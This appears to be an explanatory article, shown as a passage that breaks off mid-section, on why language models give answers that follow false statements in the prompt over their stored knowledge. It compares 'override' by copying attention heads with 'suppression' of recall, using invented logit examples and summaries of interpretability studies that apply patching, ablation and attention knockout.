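# Why language models give false or context-contradicting answers: attention overriding stored knowledge, or stored knowledge being suppressed

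## How a model recalls a stored fact and how it reads one from the prompt

A language model is a computer program that continues a prompt one word at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next word a probability and adds one of the likelier ones. To answer factual questions, it draws on its weights and the prompt. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers set during training, and they hold a great deal of information about the world. The prompt may include a document from a user or a search tool. Usually the two sources agree. When they don't, the model can repeat a falsehood from the prompt even though it would answer correctly without it, or it can ignore a correct document and give a wrong answer from its weights.

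A short prompt shows the problem:

*The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in the city of ...*

Given only the second sentence, a competent model continues with "Paris". This is the *stored answer* (papers also write "parametric answer"), which the model gives from its weights when the prompt doesn't supply an answer. "Rome" is the *context answer*, the one the prompt states. A prompt in which the two differ is a *context-memory conflict*. If the model continues with "Rome", there are two possible explanations. Parts of the model called attention heads may add more support for Rome than an intact recall of Paris can match (override), or the false sentence may weaken the recall of Paris itself (suppression of stored knowledge). Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how recall and copying work.

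### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Researchers use "hallucination" both for answers that are false about the world and for answers that are unfaithful to the text in the prompt. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) notes that surveys call these failures of factuality and of faithfulness. Older terms from research on summarisation make nearly the same distinction. An error is "intrinsic" if it contradicts the source and "extrinsic" if the source cannot verify it, though an extrinsic statement may still be true.

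In the Eiffel Tower prompt, "Rome" is faithful to the prompt but false, while "Paris" is true but unfaithful. When a passage is true, an answer that departs from it is usually false as well, except when the question has more than one right answer.

| Passage in the prompt | Answer | False about the world? | Unfaithful to the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Rome (false) | Rome | Yes | No |
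| The tower is in Rome (false) | Paris | No | Yes |
| The tower is in Paris (true) | Lyon, from a wrong stored answer | Yes | Yes |
| Names one of a firm's two founders (true) | The other founder | No | Yes |

Sadi and colleagues took 111 simple facts, placed a false version of each (for example, that Sydney is the capital of Australia) among unrelated true statements, and asked models for the fact. Every attention-based model tested with at least 410 million weights repeated the falsehood on 94.6% or more of the items with longer texts. The rate was hardly lower for facts the models had answered correctly without any text. But the prompts also contained two worked examples that asked the model to answer only from the text, so nearly all of these answers were faithful to the prompt even though they were factually wrong.

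### What happens inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words ("Eiffel" may take two or three). It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates those vectors through a stack of layers: 12 in GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers like for its size, and 32 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The running vector at each position is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a plain sum, to which every layer adds its output. At any one position, layer l does this:

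x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(l) the output of its *MLP*, or feed-forward part.

An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, mixes their contents in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the stream. Separate matrices determine where a head reads from and what information it moves. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads, which work in parallel and whose outputs add up. Because heads can't read from later positions, "Rome" in the example can't affect the first "Tower", which comes before it. The second "Tower" comes after "Rome", so the false sentence can change its vector.

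An MLP processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common interpretation is that this works as a memory, in which the first matrix tests for patterns and the second adds the content associated with the patterns that match.

After the last layer, L, the model rescales the vector at the final position and compares it with a fixed vector u(t) for each token t in its vocabulary. The result is that token's *logit*, a raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

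p(t) = exp(logit(t)) / (sum of exp(logit) over all tokens)

Since x(L) is a sum of everything the layers have added, each logit is approximately a sum as well:

logit(t) ≈ c × ( u(t)·x(0) + u(t)·a(1) + u(t)·m(1) + ... + u(t)·a(L) + u(t)·m(L) )

The formula is approximate mainly because the rescaling factor c depends on the whole vector. A researcher can use the formula to estimate how much a particular head adds to the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". The softmax denominator cancels when two tokens are compared, so log p(Paris) − log p(Rome) equals logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). This difference is the *preference margin*. If Paris has a final logit of 12 and Rome has 14, Rome is e², or about 7.4, times as probable, whatever the other tokens score.

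The sum includes only what each component adds directly. A head in layer 5 also changes the input of every later layer, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components erase what earlier ones added.

### Four ways to test a component

The *logit lens* reads the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if it came from the final layer. In the example, it would give the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" after each layer. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, use it on the stream and on the output of single components, but warn that it can mislead, especially in early layers.

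In an *ablation*, the researcher removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average over many prompts, and checks how the answer changes. If ablating a head moves the margin towards Paris, the head had been pushing it towards Rome, directly or through later layers.

*Patching* needs two runs of the model. A researcher could run the model on the second sentence of the example alone, save the vector at "Tower", and paste it over the corresponding vector in a run on the full prompt. If the model then answers "Paris" again, the difference between those two vectors contributed to the loss of that answer.

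*Attention masking*, or attention knockout, sets the attention weight between two positions to zero, so the final position can no longer read "Rome" directly. Information may still reach it through a third position, which is why experimenters usually apply the mask across several neighbouring layers.

### How a stored fact reaches the output

The standard account of recall comes from two papers. In one, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used patching on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights). They gave the model sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors of the subject's name so that it no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6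 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They could also insert a new fact by changing the weights of one MLP.

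*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces the order of steps in recall in the same model and in the larger GPT-J. When the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", without the false sentence, recall starts with *enrichment*, in which early MLPs add many attributes of the tower (Paris, France, iron and so on) to the vector at the last token of its name. Geva and colleagues measured this by reading the vector with the logit lens and counting how many of the top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to nearly half in the later layers. Cancelling the early MLP updates cut it by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

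Meanwhile, the final position takes in the relation, "is in the city of". Blocking its access to the words outside the name reduced the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. This effect occurred at earlier layers than the effect of blocking its access to the name, which reduced the probability by up to 60%. In the next step, extraction, attention heads at the final position read the enriched name and add the attribute that matches the relation. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's queries, at least one attention layer produced an update whose top token was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The heads select this attribute from many others, since the correct attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average in the enriched vector.

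In that paper, the weights of some attention head mapped the subject to the attribute in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL. So attention heads copy from the prompt, carry stored facts, and store some facts themselves. An experiment that switches off attention heads may therefore impair recall of the stored answer, "Paris", as well as copying of "Rome" from the prompt.

Later work has kept the outline but complicated nearly every part of it, especially the idea that a given fact is stored in a given layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported that the places where tracing locates a fact are often not the places where editing it works best. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer the explanation that recall takes several successive transformations of the name's vector, and that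 an edit can succeed by interfering with any one of them. They tested 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On average, the name needed no further processing after about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen, but it had to pass through several layers first. A third of the Llama paths and over three quarters of the Qwen paths skipped some layers along the way. In roughly four out of five cases, a second, deeper set of layers could do the same job. Hochman and colleagues cannot say whether a model uses these backups when nobody is interfering with it.

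Extraction is the sum of several processes. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) separates heads that read the subject and add its attributes, relevant or not, from heads that read the relation and add plausible answers of the right kind. Other heads do both, and MLPs boost the plausible answers further. For the Eiffel Tower's city, one group would raise Paris, France and iron, another would raise a range of cities, and Paris would get the highest total because both raise it. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes a different order of steps. In its account of "The capital of France is", heads carry "France" to the final position and a late MLP there turns it into "Paris", although one of the heads can already do part of the conversion.

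These accounts are compatible if models use several routes at once, and recent evidence suggests they do. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to tell which of five relations a sentence expressed. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time when they used the outputs of the attention heads just before the answer, but only about 65% of the time when limited to what those heads had drawn from the last token of the subject's name, so much of the information about the relation comes from elsewhere. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined questions whose answer depends on a year in the prompt. In four open models, the year affected the answer through two parallel routes, one through the vector of the subject's name and one straight to the final position,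 and most queries used both. Words elsewhere in the prompt can therefore change what a model recalls at the name, even when the prompt doesn't conflict with stored knowledge.

Model families may also differ. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing experiments on small models and found the familiar early MLP pattern in GPT and Llama. In models built on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention mattered more. Their tests did not all agree, since restoring or zeroing early attention had a large effect but freezing it in its damaged state changed little. The Qwen result may also have a more modest explanation. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) had already found strong early attention effects in GPT-J and attributed them to the model assembling a name that spans several tokens. If attention cannot join "Eiffel"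 to "Tower", the MLPs cannot look up the right name, and recall will fail wherever the fact is stored.

### How a model copies from the prompt

Explaining "Rome" requires a different mechanism, *induction heads*. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied these heads in 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the logit of B.

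This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "Rome" includes information about "in". When the text reaches "in" for the second time, the later head looks for positions that contain this information, finds "Rome", and raises its score (logit) as the next token. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by two behaviours, prefix matching (attending to the token that followed the current one earlier in the text) and copying (raising that token's logit), and they test for both on repeated sequences of random tokens. Random tokens have no truth value, and the basic rule works on any pair of tokens, so a false sentence triggers it as readily as a true one.

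The running example ends in "of", which occurs nowhere earlier, so literal matching would promote "Rome" a few words too soon, right after "in". To produce "Rome" at the end, the model needs to match "is in the city of" loosely with "is in". Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads perform such approximate matching. Ortu and colleagues avoid the issue by repeating the wording exactly, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by".

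It is less certain how much large models rely on induction heads to use their prompts. Olsson and colleagues have causal evidence from ablations for small models without MLPs, but they rate their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. Large models do have induction heads. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) found them in OPT-66B, which has 66 billion weights. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B (3%) score 0.3 or more on prefix matching, with a few as high as 0.98.

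Copying is spread much more evenly across heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier pruning work in which a model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute a little to copying. The broader term *copying head* is therefore useful for any head that reads a token in the prompt and raises that token's score, however the head found it.

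At the final "of" in the example, some attention heads read the enriched second "Tower" and raise the score for "Paris", while others read "Rome" and raise the score for "Rome". Both effects are added into the same sum. But the second "Tower" also comes after "Rome", so the false sentence may already have changed what the MLPs recalled at that token.

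## The two accounts and what each predicts

The override and suppression accounts differ on how much recall adds to the score of "Paris" once the false sentence is in the prompt. If recall adds less than usual, "Rome" can outscore "Paris" with less support from copying.

Comparing scores from prompts with and without the sentence takes some care. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that logits have an arbitrary baseline, since adding 1 to all of them leaves the output unchanged. A logit of 8 for "Paris" can therefore mean different things in different prompts. One remedy is to measure both answers against a third that neither the weights nor the passage supports, such as London:

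recall strength: R = logit(Paris) − logit(London)

context support: C = logit(Rome) − logit(London)

preference margin = R − C

*Override* means that the passage leaves R unchanged and C rises above R. *Suppression of stored knowledge* means that the passage lowers R. In a real experiment, averaging over several unsupported cities would be safer than using London alone, because a passage may happen to raise or lower the value for any one city.

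Both definitions concern only the part of the Paris logit that comes from recall. If recall worked normally and a late component then lowered the Paris logit, the scores would still look like suppression.

### A worked example

The logits below are invented.

| | Question alone | With the passage: override | With the passage: suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Rome | 0 | 11 | 5 |
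| London | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recall strength (R) | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| Context support (C) | −3 | 8 | 2 |
| Preference margin | 8 | −3 | −3 |

Under both accounts, the model answers "Rome" when given the passage, with a margin of −3, which makes Rome about 20 times as probable as Paris. Neither the answer nor the margin therefore shows which account is correct.

The probability of the stored answer is hardly more useful. If these were the only three possible answers, Paris would drop from 99.3% to 4.7% under override, even though its logit is unchanged, and to 4.2% under suppression. London's probability differs most clearly, at 0.03% under override and 11.4% under suppression.

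*From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) reports that models make minimal use of stored knowledge when they have context. For 50 facts in Llama-2 7B, the experimenters corrupted the input and measured how much restoring the MLPs at the subject's name raised the answer's probability. The increase was 0.2 without context and 0.0375 with it. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting logits. Strong support from the context could therefore shrink the measured effect even if recall were intact. The corruption also differed between conditions, covering only the name in the one without context but the name and the whole context in the other.

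Layer-by-layer readings can also fail to distinguish the two accounts. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They used the logit lens to track the gap in log-probability between the false capital and the true one, which opened decisively only in the second half of the network. This shows roughly where the preference becomes visible, but the gap could open because the false capital's log-probability rises or because the true one's falls.

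Ortu and colleagues plotted the logits of the stored answer and the prompt's answer separately. In GPT-2 small, both rose through the layers to about 15, even though the prompt contradicted the stored answer. They used only facts that the model completed correctly on its own, but they did not compare the stored answer's logit with and without the contradiction. So the rise shows that the model recalled the fact to some extent, but not whether recall was as strong as usual.

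### Removing the copying, or restoring the recall

Two interventions on the invented model give different answers under the two accounts.

If an experimenter removes everything that copying adds to "Rome", the override account predicts scores of 8 for Paris, 0 for Rome and 3 for London, so the model answers "Paris". The suppression account predicts the same scores for Rome and London but only 2 for Paris, so the model answers "London", which contradicts both the passage and the fact stored in the weights.

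The experimenter could instead leave the copying alone and restore the enrichment by patching in the name's MLP outputs from a run on the question alone. Under the override account, the patched outputs match the ones they replace, so "Rome" still leads "Paris" by 11 to 8. Under the suppression account, the patch brings "Paris" back up to 8, above "Rome" at 5.

Patching experiments often use prompts about different subjects. *PatchLens* (2026), for example, explains the method by pasting activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". The restoration test must use the same landmark in both runs and change only the passage. Otherwise, an unusually strong "Paris" signal pasted in from elsewhere could outweigh "Rome" even if the passage had never weakened recall.

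The experimenter should also cut the copying only by stopping the final position from reading "Rome", leaving the name's access to the passage intact. Deleting "Rome", or changing its vector in an early layer, removes its effect on every later position, including the second "Tower". Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, made this broader kind of change. They computed the average difference between a model's internal states for irrelevant and relevant contexts, multiplied it by 30, and added it at the tokens of the false answer. In Gemma2-2B, this raised the share of correct stored answers on one set of questions from near zero to 66%. The stored facts were therefore still recoverable, but both accounts predict that.

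Models can also compensate for a removed component. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components restored about 70% of a lost contribution. If that happened here, removing the copying would leave Rome at 7.7 under override, just behind Paris at 8. Under suppression, it would leave Rome at 3.5, still ahead of London and Paris. An experimenter who saw the model still answer "Rome" might wrongly conclude that the removed heads did no copying.

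### A question of degree

The two accounts are the ends of a scale. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) uses causal mediation analysis, a method for dividing the total effect of a change among the routes it takes. The total effect is the outcome with the change minus the outcome without it:

TE = Y(X ← 1) − Y(X ← 0)

In the worked example, the total effect of the passage's presence on the preference margin is −3 − 8 = −11 under either account. Under override, the rise in Rome's score accounts for all 11 points of the drop. Under suppression, the fall in Paris's score accounts for 6 points and the rise in Rome's for 5, so copying still produces nearly half the effect.

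Intermediate cases are also possible. Let f be the drop in Paris's score, and keep the margin at −3, so that the scores with the passage are 8 − f for Paris, 11 − f for Rome and 3 for London. Removing the copying brings back "Paris" whenever f is below 5, because Paris's score is then still higher than London's. Restoring the enrichment brings back "Paris" whenever f is above 3, because Rome's score is then below Paris's restored score of 8.

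If f is 4, either intervention alone changes the answer. A researcher who tried only the first would report override, and one who tried only the second would report suppression. If f is 2, recall has weakened, but restoring it still leaves Rome ahead by 9 to 8. Placing a model on the scale therefore requires measuring how much each answer's score changes, as well as which answer comes out.

### What each test should show

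*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) is the most direct experimental comparison of two such accounts. It studied models that process images as well as text. One of its explanations is suppression of stored knowledge as defined here. The other is that recall is weaker to begin with when the entity appears as a written name than when it appears in a picture, and that attention heads overwrite what is recalled with information from the context. This differs slightly from override as defined here, which doesn't require weak recall, since even a strongly recalled fact can be outweighed by stronger copying.

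The table lists their tests, adapted to the Eiffel Tower prompt, along with the tests from the worked example. In the table, "the name" means the second mention of "Eiffel Tower", which is in the question.

| Test | Override | Suppression of stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the margin with and without the passage | Falls from 8 to −3 | Falls from 8 to −3 |
| Compare R with and without the passage | Stays at 5 | Falls from 5 to −1 |
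| Stop the final position from copying "Rome" | Paris | London, or a weakened Paris if the fall is smaller |
| Remove the MLP outputs at the name | Paris loses a lot of support | Paris loses little, having little left to lose |
| Paste in the name's MLP outputs from the question alone | Rome | Paris |
| Stop the name from reading the passage | Rome | Paris |
| Do the same, but hold the name's MLP outputs at their values in the conflict run | Rome | Rome |

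The last row is a control for indirect copying. Attention heads may write "Rome" into the vector at the second "Tower", from which later heads carry it to the final position. Blocking attention from the name to the passage would then shift the margin towards Paris only by reducing support for Rome, and the shift would remain with the MLP outputs held fixed. If the passage had instead weakened the MLPs, most of the shift would disappear. Paraselli and colleagues used this comparison to decide between their explanations.

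The predictions in the suppression column apply when the loss happens during enrichment, but recall can also weaken at extraction, when heads at the final position read the name. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among positions. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on "Tower" without the passage, and 30% on "Tower" and 60% on "Rome" with it. This shift raises Rome and lowers Paris, while the name's vector still contains everything it did before. It counts as suppression under the definition above because R falls, but pasting in the original MLP outputs would not repair it.

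The result depends on whether the experimenter blocks attention before or after the softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to one. Ortu and colleagues changed the weights after the softmax, so the other weights stayed as they were. Zeroing the weight on "Rome" at that stage still leaves the head giving "Tower" only 30%, and the loss of recall remains visible. Blocking "Rome" before the softmax returns the freed attention to "Tower", which restores "Paris" and makes the result look like override.

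### What to compare the conflict prompt with

A test can measure a loss of recall only if the model recalls the fact when the prompt contains no conflicting statement. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and all the GPT-2 models recalled none of the book authors in their test set, even with no false statement in the prompt. When those models repeat a false author, there is no stored answer to override or suppress. The question also needs the same wording with and without the conflict, because rewording alone changed the rate at which Qwen3-14B gave the stored answer under conflict by up to 95 percentage points.

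Text that contradicts nothing can still change how often a model follows a false statement. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia, the share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, the same kind of filler lowered that share, by as much as 28 percentage points in Qwen3 and 39 in Ministral. The filler named no countries or capitals, so it gave the models no other answer to copy. It may have changed how the models recalled stored knowledge, how they copied from the context, or both.

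Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, goes further by arguing that any context reduces the use of stored knowledge. His example is a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* and is then asked the same question after a passage on medieval poetry. As evidence, he cites a figure from *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) that models disregarded their stored answer in over 60% of cases. But that paper also found that models use stored knowledge better when the context is irrelevant than in most of the other conditions it tested.

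A good design therefore needs a third run, with an unrelated passage of similar length and layout. If R falls as far in that run as in the conflict run, the fall comes from having any passage in the prompt. Only a further fall in the conflict run can come from the contradiction.

### Three uses of "suppression"

Papers on this subject use "suppression" for at least three processes inside a model, and these do not all favour the same answer.

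Under the suppression account, the passage weakens the model's recall of "Paris", which makes the model more likely to give the passage's answer. Paraselli and colleagues propose this kind of suppression for written names.

*CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) uses "parametric suppression" for nearly the reverse, in which late MLPs replace the context's answer with a stored one. Here "parametric" describes the source of the interference. In the paper's example, the passage says a housing scheme began in 1980, but the model answers 1979.

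*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes *negative heads*, attention heads that lower the score of a token already in the prompt when earlier layers predict it again. After "All's fair in love and", such a head lowers the score of a second "love", so "war" scores highest. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, it would lower the score of "Rome", which would help "Paris" without changing the recall of Paris. The 11 points added to Rome in the worked example could therefore be a net figure, such as 13 from copying heads minus 2 from negative heads.

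The word also has looser uses. Farahani and colleagues apply it to their own intervention, which reduces copying from the context. *Understanding the Interplay* uses it to describe how models make less use of what they know when the prompt contains context. The same paper found that instructions such as "Trust Yourself" brought back much of the missing knowledge, so a model can omit a stored answer from its output and still be able to give it.

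Mixing up these meanings can lead to explaining the wrong failure. For example, Jeripity Venkata explains why context suppresses stored knowledge by citing copying heads that fail to retain the context and MLPs that overwrite it with stored facts. Both mechanisms would make the model more likely to give the stored answer.

### Which source lost, and how

Two questions avoid the ambiguity. The first is whether the losing answer came from the weights or the prompt. The second is whether that answer had its normal support and the other answer had more, or whether something had reduced its support.

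When the stored answer loses, it was overridden if its support stayed intact but another answer had more, and suppressed if its own support was reduced. The same distinction applies when the context answer loses. The model may copy "1980" as strongly as usual while recall adds more support to "1979", the copying may be weak, or a later component may reduce support for "1980" after the model has copied it. The overwriting that Ma and colleagues describe could involve either adding to the stored answer or subtracting from the copied one, and these need to be measured separately.

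Experiments that measure only a model's outputs can usually show only whether it followed the context or its stored knowledge, not why. Jeripity Venkata gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 false statements about films, books and similar subjects. The model followed them 99.1% of the time when they came directly before the question, and 85.1% of the time when it had first given its own answer in the conversation. In the second case, attention heads could also copy the model's earlier answer from the prompt, so the lower rate could come from stronger recall, from copying that answer, or from less copying of the false one.

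## Attention heads that copy the prompt's answer over the stored one

Since 2023, several research groups have found attention heads that copy a false answer from the prompt, as the override account requires. Some groups also switched those heads off to see whether the model then gave the stored answer. Few of the groups checked whether the model recalled the stored answer as strongly as it would have without the false statement.

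The experiments from 2023 and 2024 used models that are now outdated, such as GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. These models are small by current standards, and most were not trained to follow instructions. Later work applies many of the same methods to newer models.

### Heads that copy false examples

An early study of such heads used classification tasks instead of stored facts. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 labelled examples and then a new item to label. In some prompts, every example was consistently mislabelled. In a toy version, garlic and kale had the label "sport", and the model had to label "beet". Across 14 real datasets, GPT-J (6 billion weights) was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 wrong examples than after 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it moved towards the wrong label that the examples taught,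 so it was copying the examples rather than guessing.

Measured with the logit lens, GPT-J's accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples up to about layer 13, then rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. On all but one dataset, reading the answer after layer 16 gave better accuracy than running the whole model. Attention caused most of this late drop. With wrong examples, average accuracy was 37.4%. It rose to 47.6% when Halawi and colleagues zeroed the attention heads after layer 16, but only to 38.0% when they zeroed the MLPs there. Neither change helped in the larger GPT-NeoX.

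They then looked for heads that attend from the new item to the labels of earlier items of the same class. Zeroing the five strongest of these in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average and reduced accuracy only slightly when the examples were correct. On the toy task, these heads raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random heads, the average difference was −0.04.

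This looks like override, since the correct label often scores highest in the middle layers and late heads then promote the wrong one. But accuracy only measures which label scores higher, so the correct label's own score could also have fallen in the late layers. Zeroing the five heads also left more than half of the gap. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some components, or that zeroing a head gives later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive.

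*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a later study of arithmetic, gives a clearer example of a model computing the true answer despite a false prompt. The study used worked sums whose answers are all off by one. It identified two further groups of heads involved in handling false examples, and it describes the models as working in two steps, with the second building on the result of the first. A model that works this way has to compute the correct sum before it can give an answer that is off by one. So, at least in arithmetic, a prompt can produce a false answer without disrupting the computation of the true one.

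### Scaling one head and removing many

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts that stated a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital. They paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4b gave the stored capital in 43% of them and the false one from the prompt in 26%.

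The result depended partly on how often the names appeared in the training data. Models kept the stored capital more often when the country was common in that data, as expected if stronger recall is harder to override. They also followed the false statement less often when the false city was common. Simple copying doesn't explain this second effect, because it should work equally well for any city.

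To find the heads involved, Yu and colleagues calculated how much each head added directly to the logits of the two cities. They then multiplied the output of one head at a time by a constant. A "memory head" in layer 15 that favoured the stored capital had the largest effect. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of false answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share of stored answers to 4%.

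The negative multiplier makes the head lower the score of Warsaw, the stored answer, rather than just stop raising it. The intervention therefore produces the false answer in a way that is closer to suppression than to override. Turning down a head that favoured the false city would test override more directly, but neither that nor turning up the memory head raised the share of stored answers by more than about 7 percentage points. Copying may involve too many heads for any one to matter much. Yu and colleagues offer another possibility, that MLPs store the facts and adjusting attention alone cannot strengthen them enough.

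The memory head's weights mainly promoted geographical words. The same intervention failed on CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many fields, where it made both the stored and the false answers less common and invalid answers more common.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, removed many heads at once. They used almost the same prompts but kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement. To find the heads that supported "Rome" as the capital of France, they made a second version of the prompt, replacing "Rome" with a placeholder for an unknown word. They copied one head's output from the run on this version into the original run, held all the other heads fixed, and measured how much the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" changed. Then they set the most influential heads to zero, using a separate set of questions to choose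 how many to remove.

| Model | Stored answer before | Stored answer after | Context answer after | Any other answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% | 97.9% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% | 93.3% | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3% | 98.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Across eight models, the share of stored answers rose from 49.7% to 93.7%. Prompting the models to answer from memory worked much less well, and in GPT-2 XL it cut the share of stored answers from 59.2% to 12.5%.

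The table's last column is the most useful for choosing between the two accounts. In the worked example, removing the copying gives "Paris" if recall is intact, but "London" if the passage has badly weakened it. Once the copying was removed, these models hardly ever gave a third answer, so the false statement had not wiped out recall of the capital, though it may still have weakened it.

Setting a head to zero removes it at every position, including the second "France", which is in the question. The removal may therefore have restored recall there as well as stopped the copying. Jin and colleagues did not separate these effects.

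Removing the heads that Jin and colleagues found using capitals also worked on other relations, though less well. In GPT-2 XL, it raised the share of stored answers from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages and from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. These relations are all geographical, so the results don't show whether removing the heads would work on the wider range of facts in CounterFact. Jin and colleagues did not measure how removing the heads affects a model's other abilities.

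### Where the final position reads the stored answer

Jin and colleagues also blocked attention in GPT-2 XL from the final position to particular words, separately for prompts where the model gave the stored answer and prompts where it followed the false statement. When the model gave the stored answer, blocking "Rome" in the middle and late layers made "Paris" more likely, while blocking the first "France", in the false statement, made "Paris" less likely. The model also drew some of its stored knowledge from the "France" in the question.

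The first "France" comes before "Rome", so the false city can't have changed what the MLPs retrieved there. Suppression during enrichment therefore can't affect what the model reads from that mention, although heads at the final position could still attend to it less. Many experiments on context-memory conflict, including those with the Eiffel Tower prompt's layout, name the subject before the false answer, which gives the model an unaffected copy of the name that it wouldn't have if the false answer came first.

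In another test, Jin and colleagues put a true statement before the false one, so that the prompt contained both "Paris" and "Rome". GPT-2 XL then gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention suggested that the model now copied "Paris" from the prompt and no longer extracted it from the country's name. If so, having the answer in the prompt can reduce the use of stored knowledge even when the two agree, which would be a loss at extraction. A simpler explanation is that the heads were still using both sources, and blocking one had little effect on the probability of "Paris" because the other still supplied it.

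### Adding up each head's contribution

Ortu and colleagues measured which parts of the model make the context answer score higher than the stored one. They took 10,000 facts from CounterFact and put a false version of each after the word "Redefine:", as in the iPhone example. In GPT-2 small, the context answer scored higher in 96% of prompts. (One sentence in the paper has the two answers reversed, but this is clearly a slip, given the other results.) In Pythia-6.9B, the stored answer won more often, in 30% of prompts.

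The exact repetition in these prompts makes copying easy. The word "Redefine" also suggests that the new statement should be accepted, so "Google" is arguably the right continuation. The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would follow a false document in ordinary use.

Ortu and colleagues calculated how much each component added to the logit of "Google" at the final position, minus how much it added to the logit of "Apple". In GPT-2 small, the first five layers contributed almost nothing to this difference. In later layers, attention nearly always contributed more than the MLPs, and much of this came from a few heads. Heads 2 and 10 in layer 7 produced 75% of that layer's contribution towards "Google", and heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 produced 65% of that layer's contribution. The main heads that raised the logit of "Google" relative to "Apple" all attended to "Google"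 in the prompt, as copying heads should, but so did two heads that lower its score.

Head 0 in layer 10 also favoured the context answer. Lv and colleagues found that it carries the country's name to the final position when GPT-2 small recalls a capital, so removing it could affect recall as well as copying.

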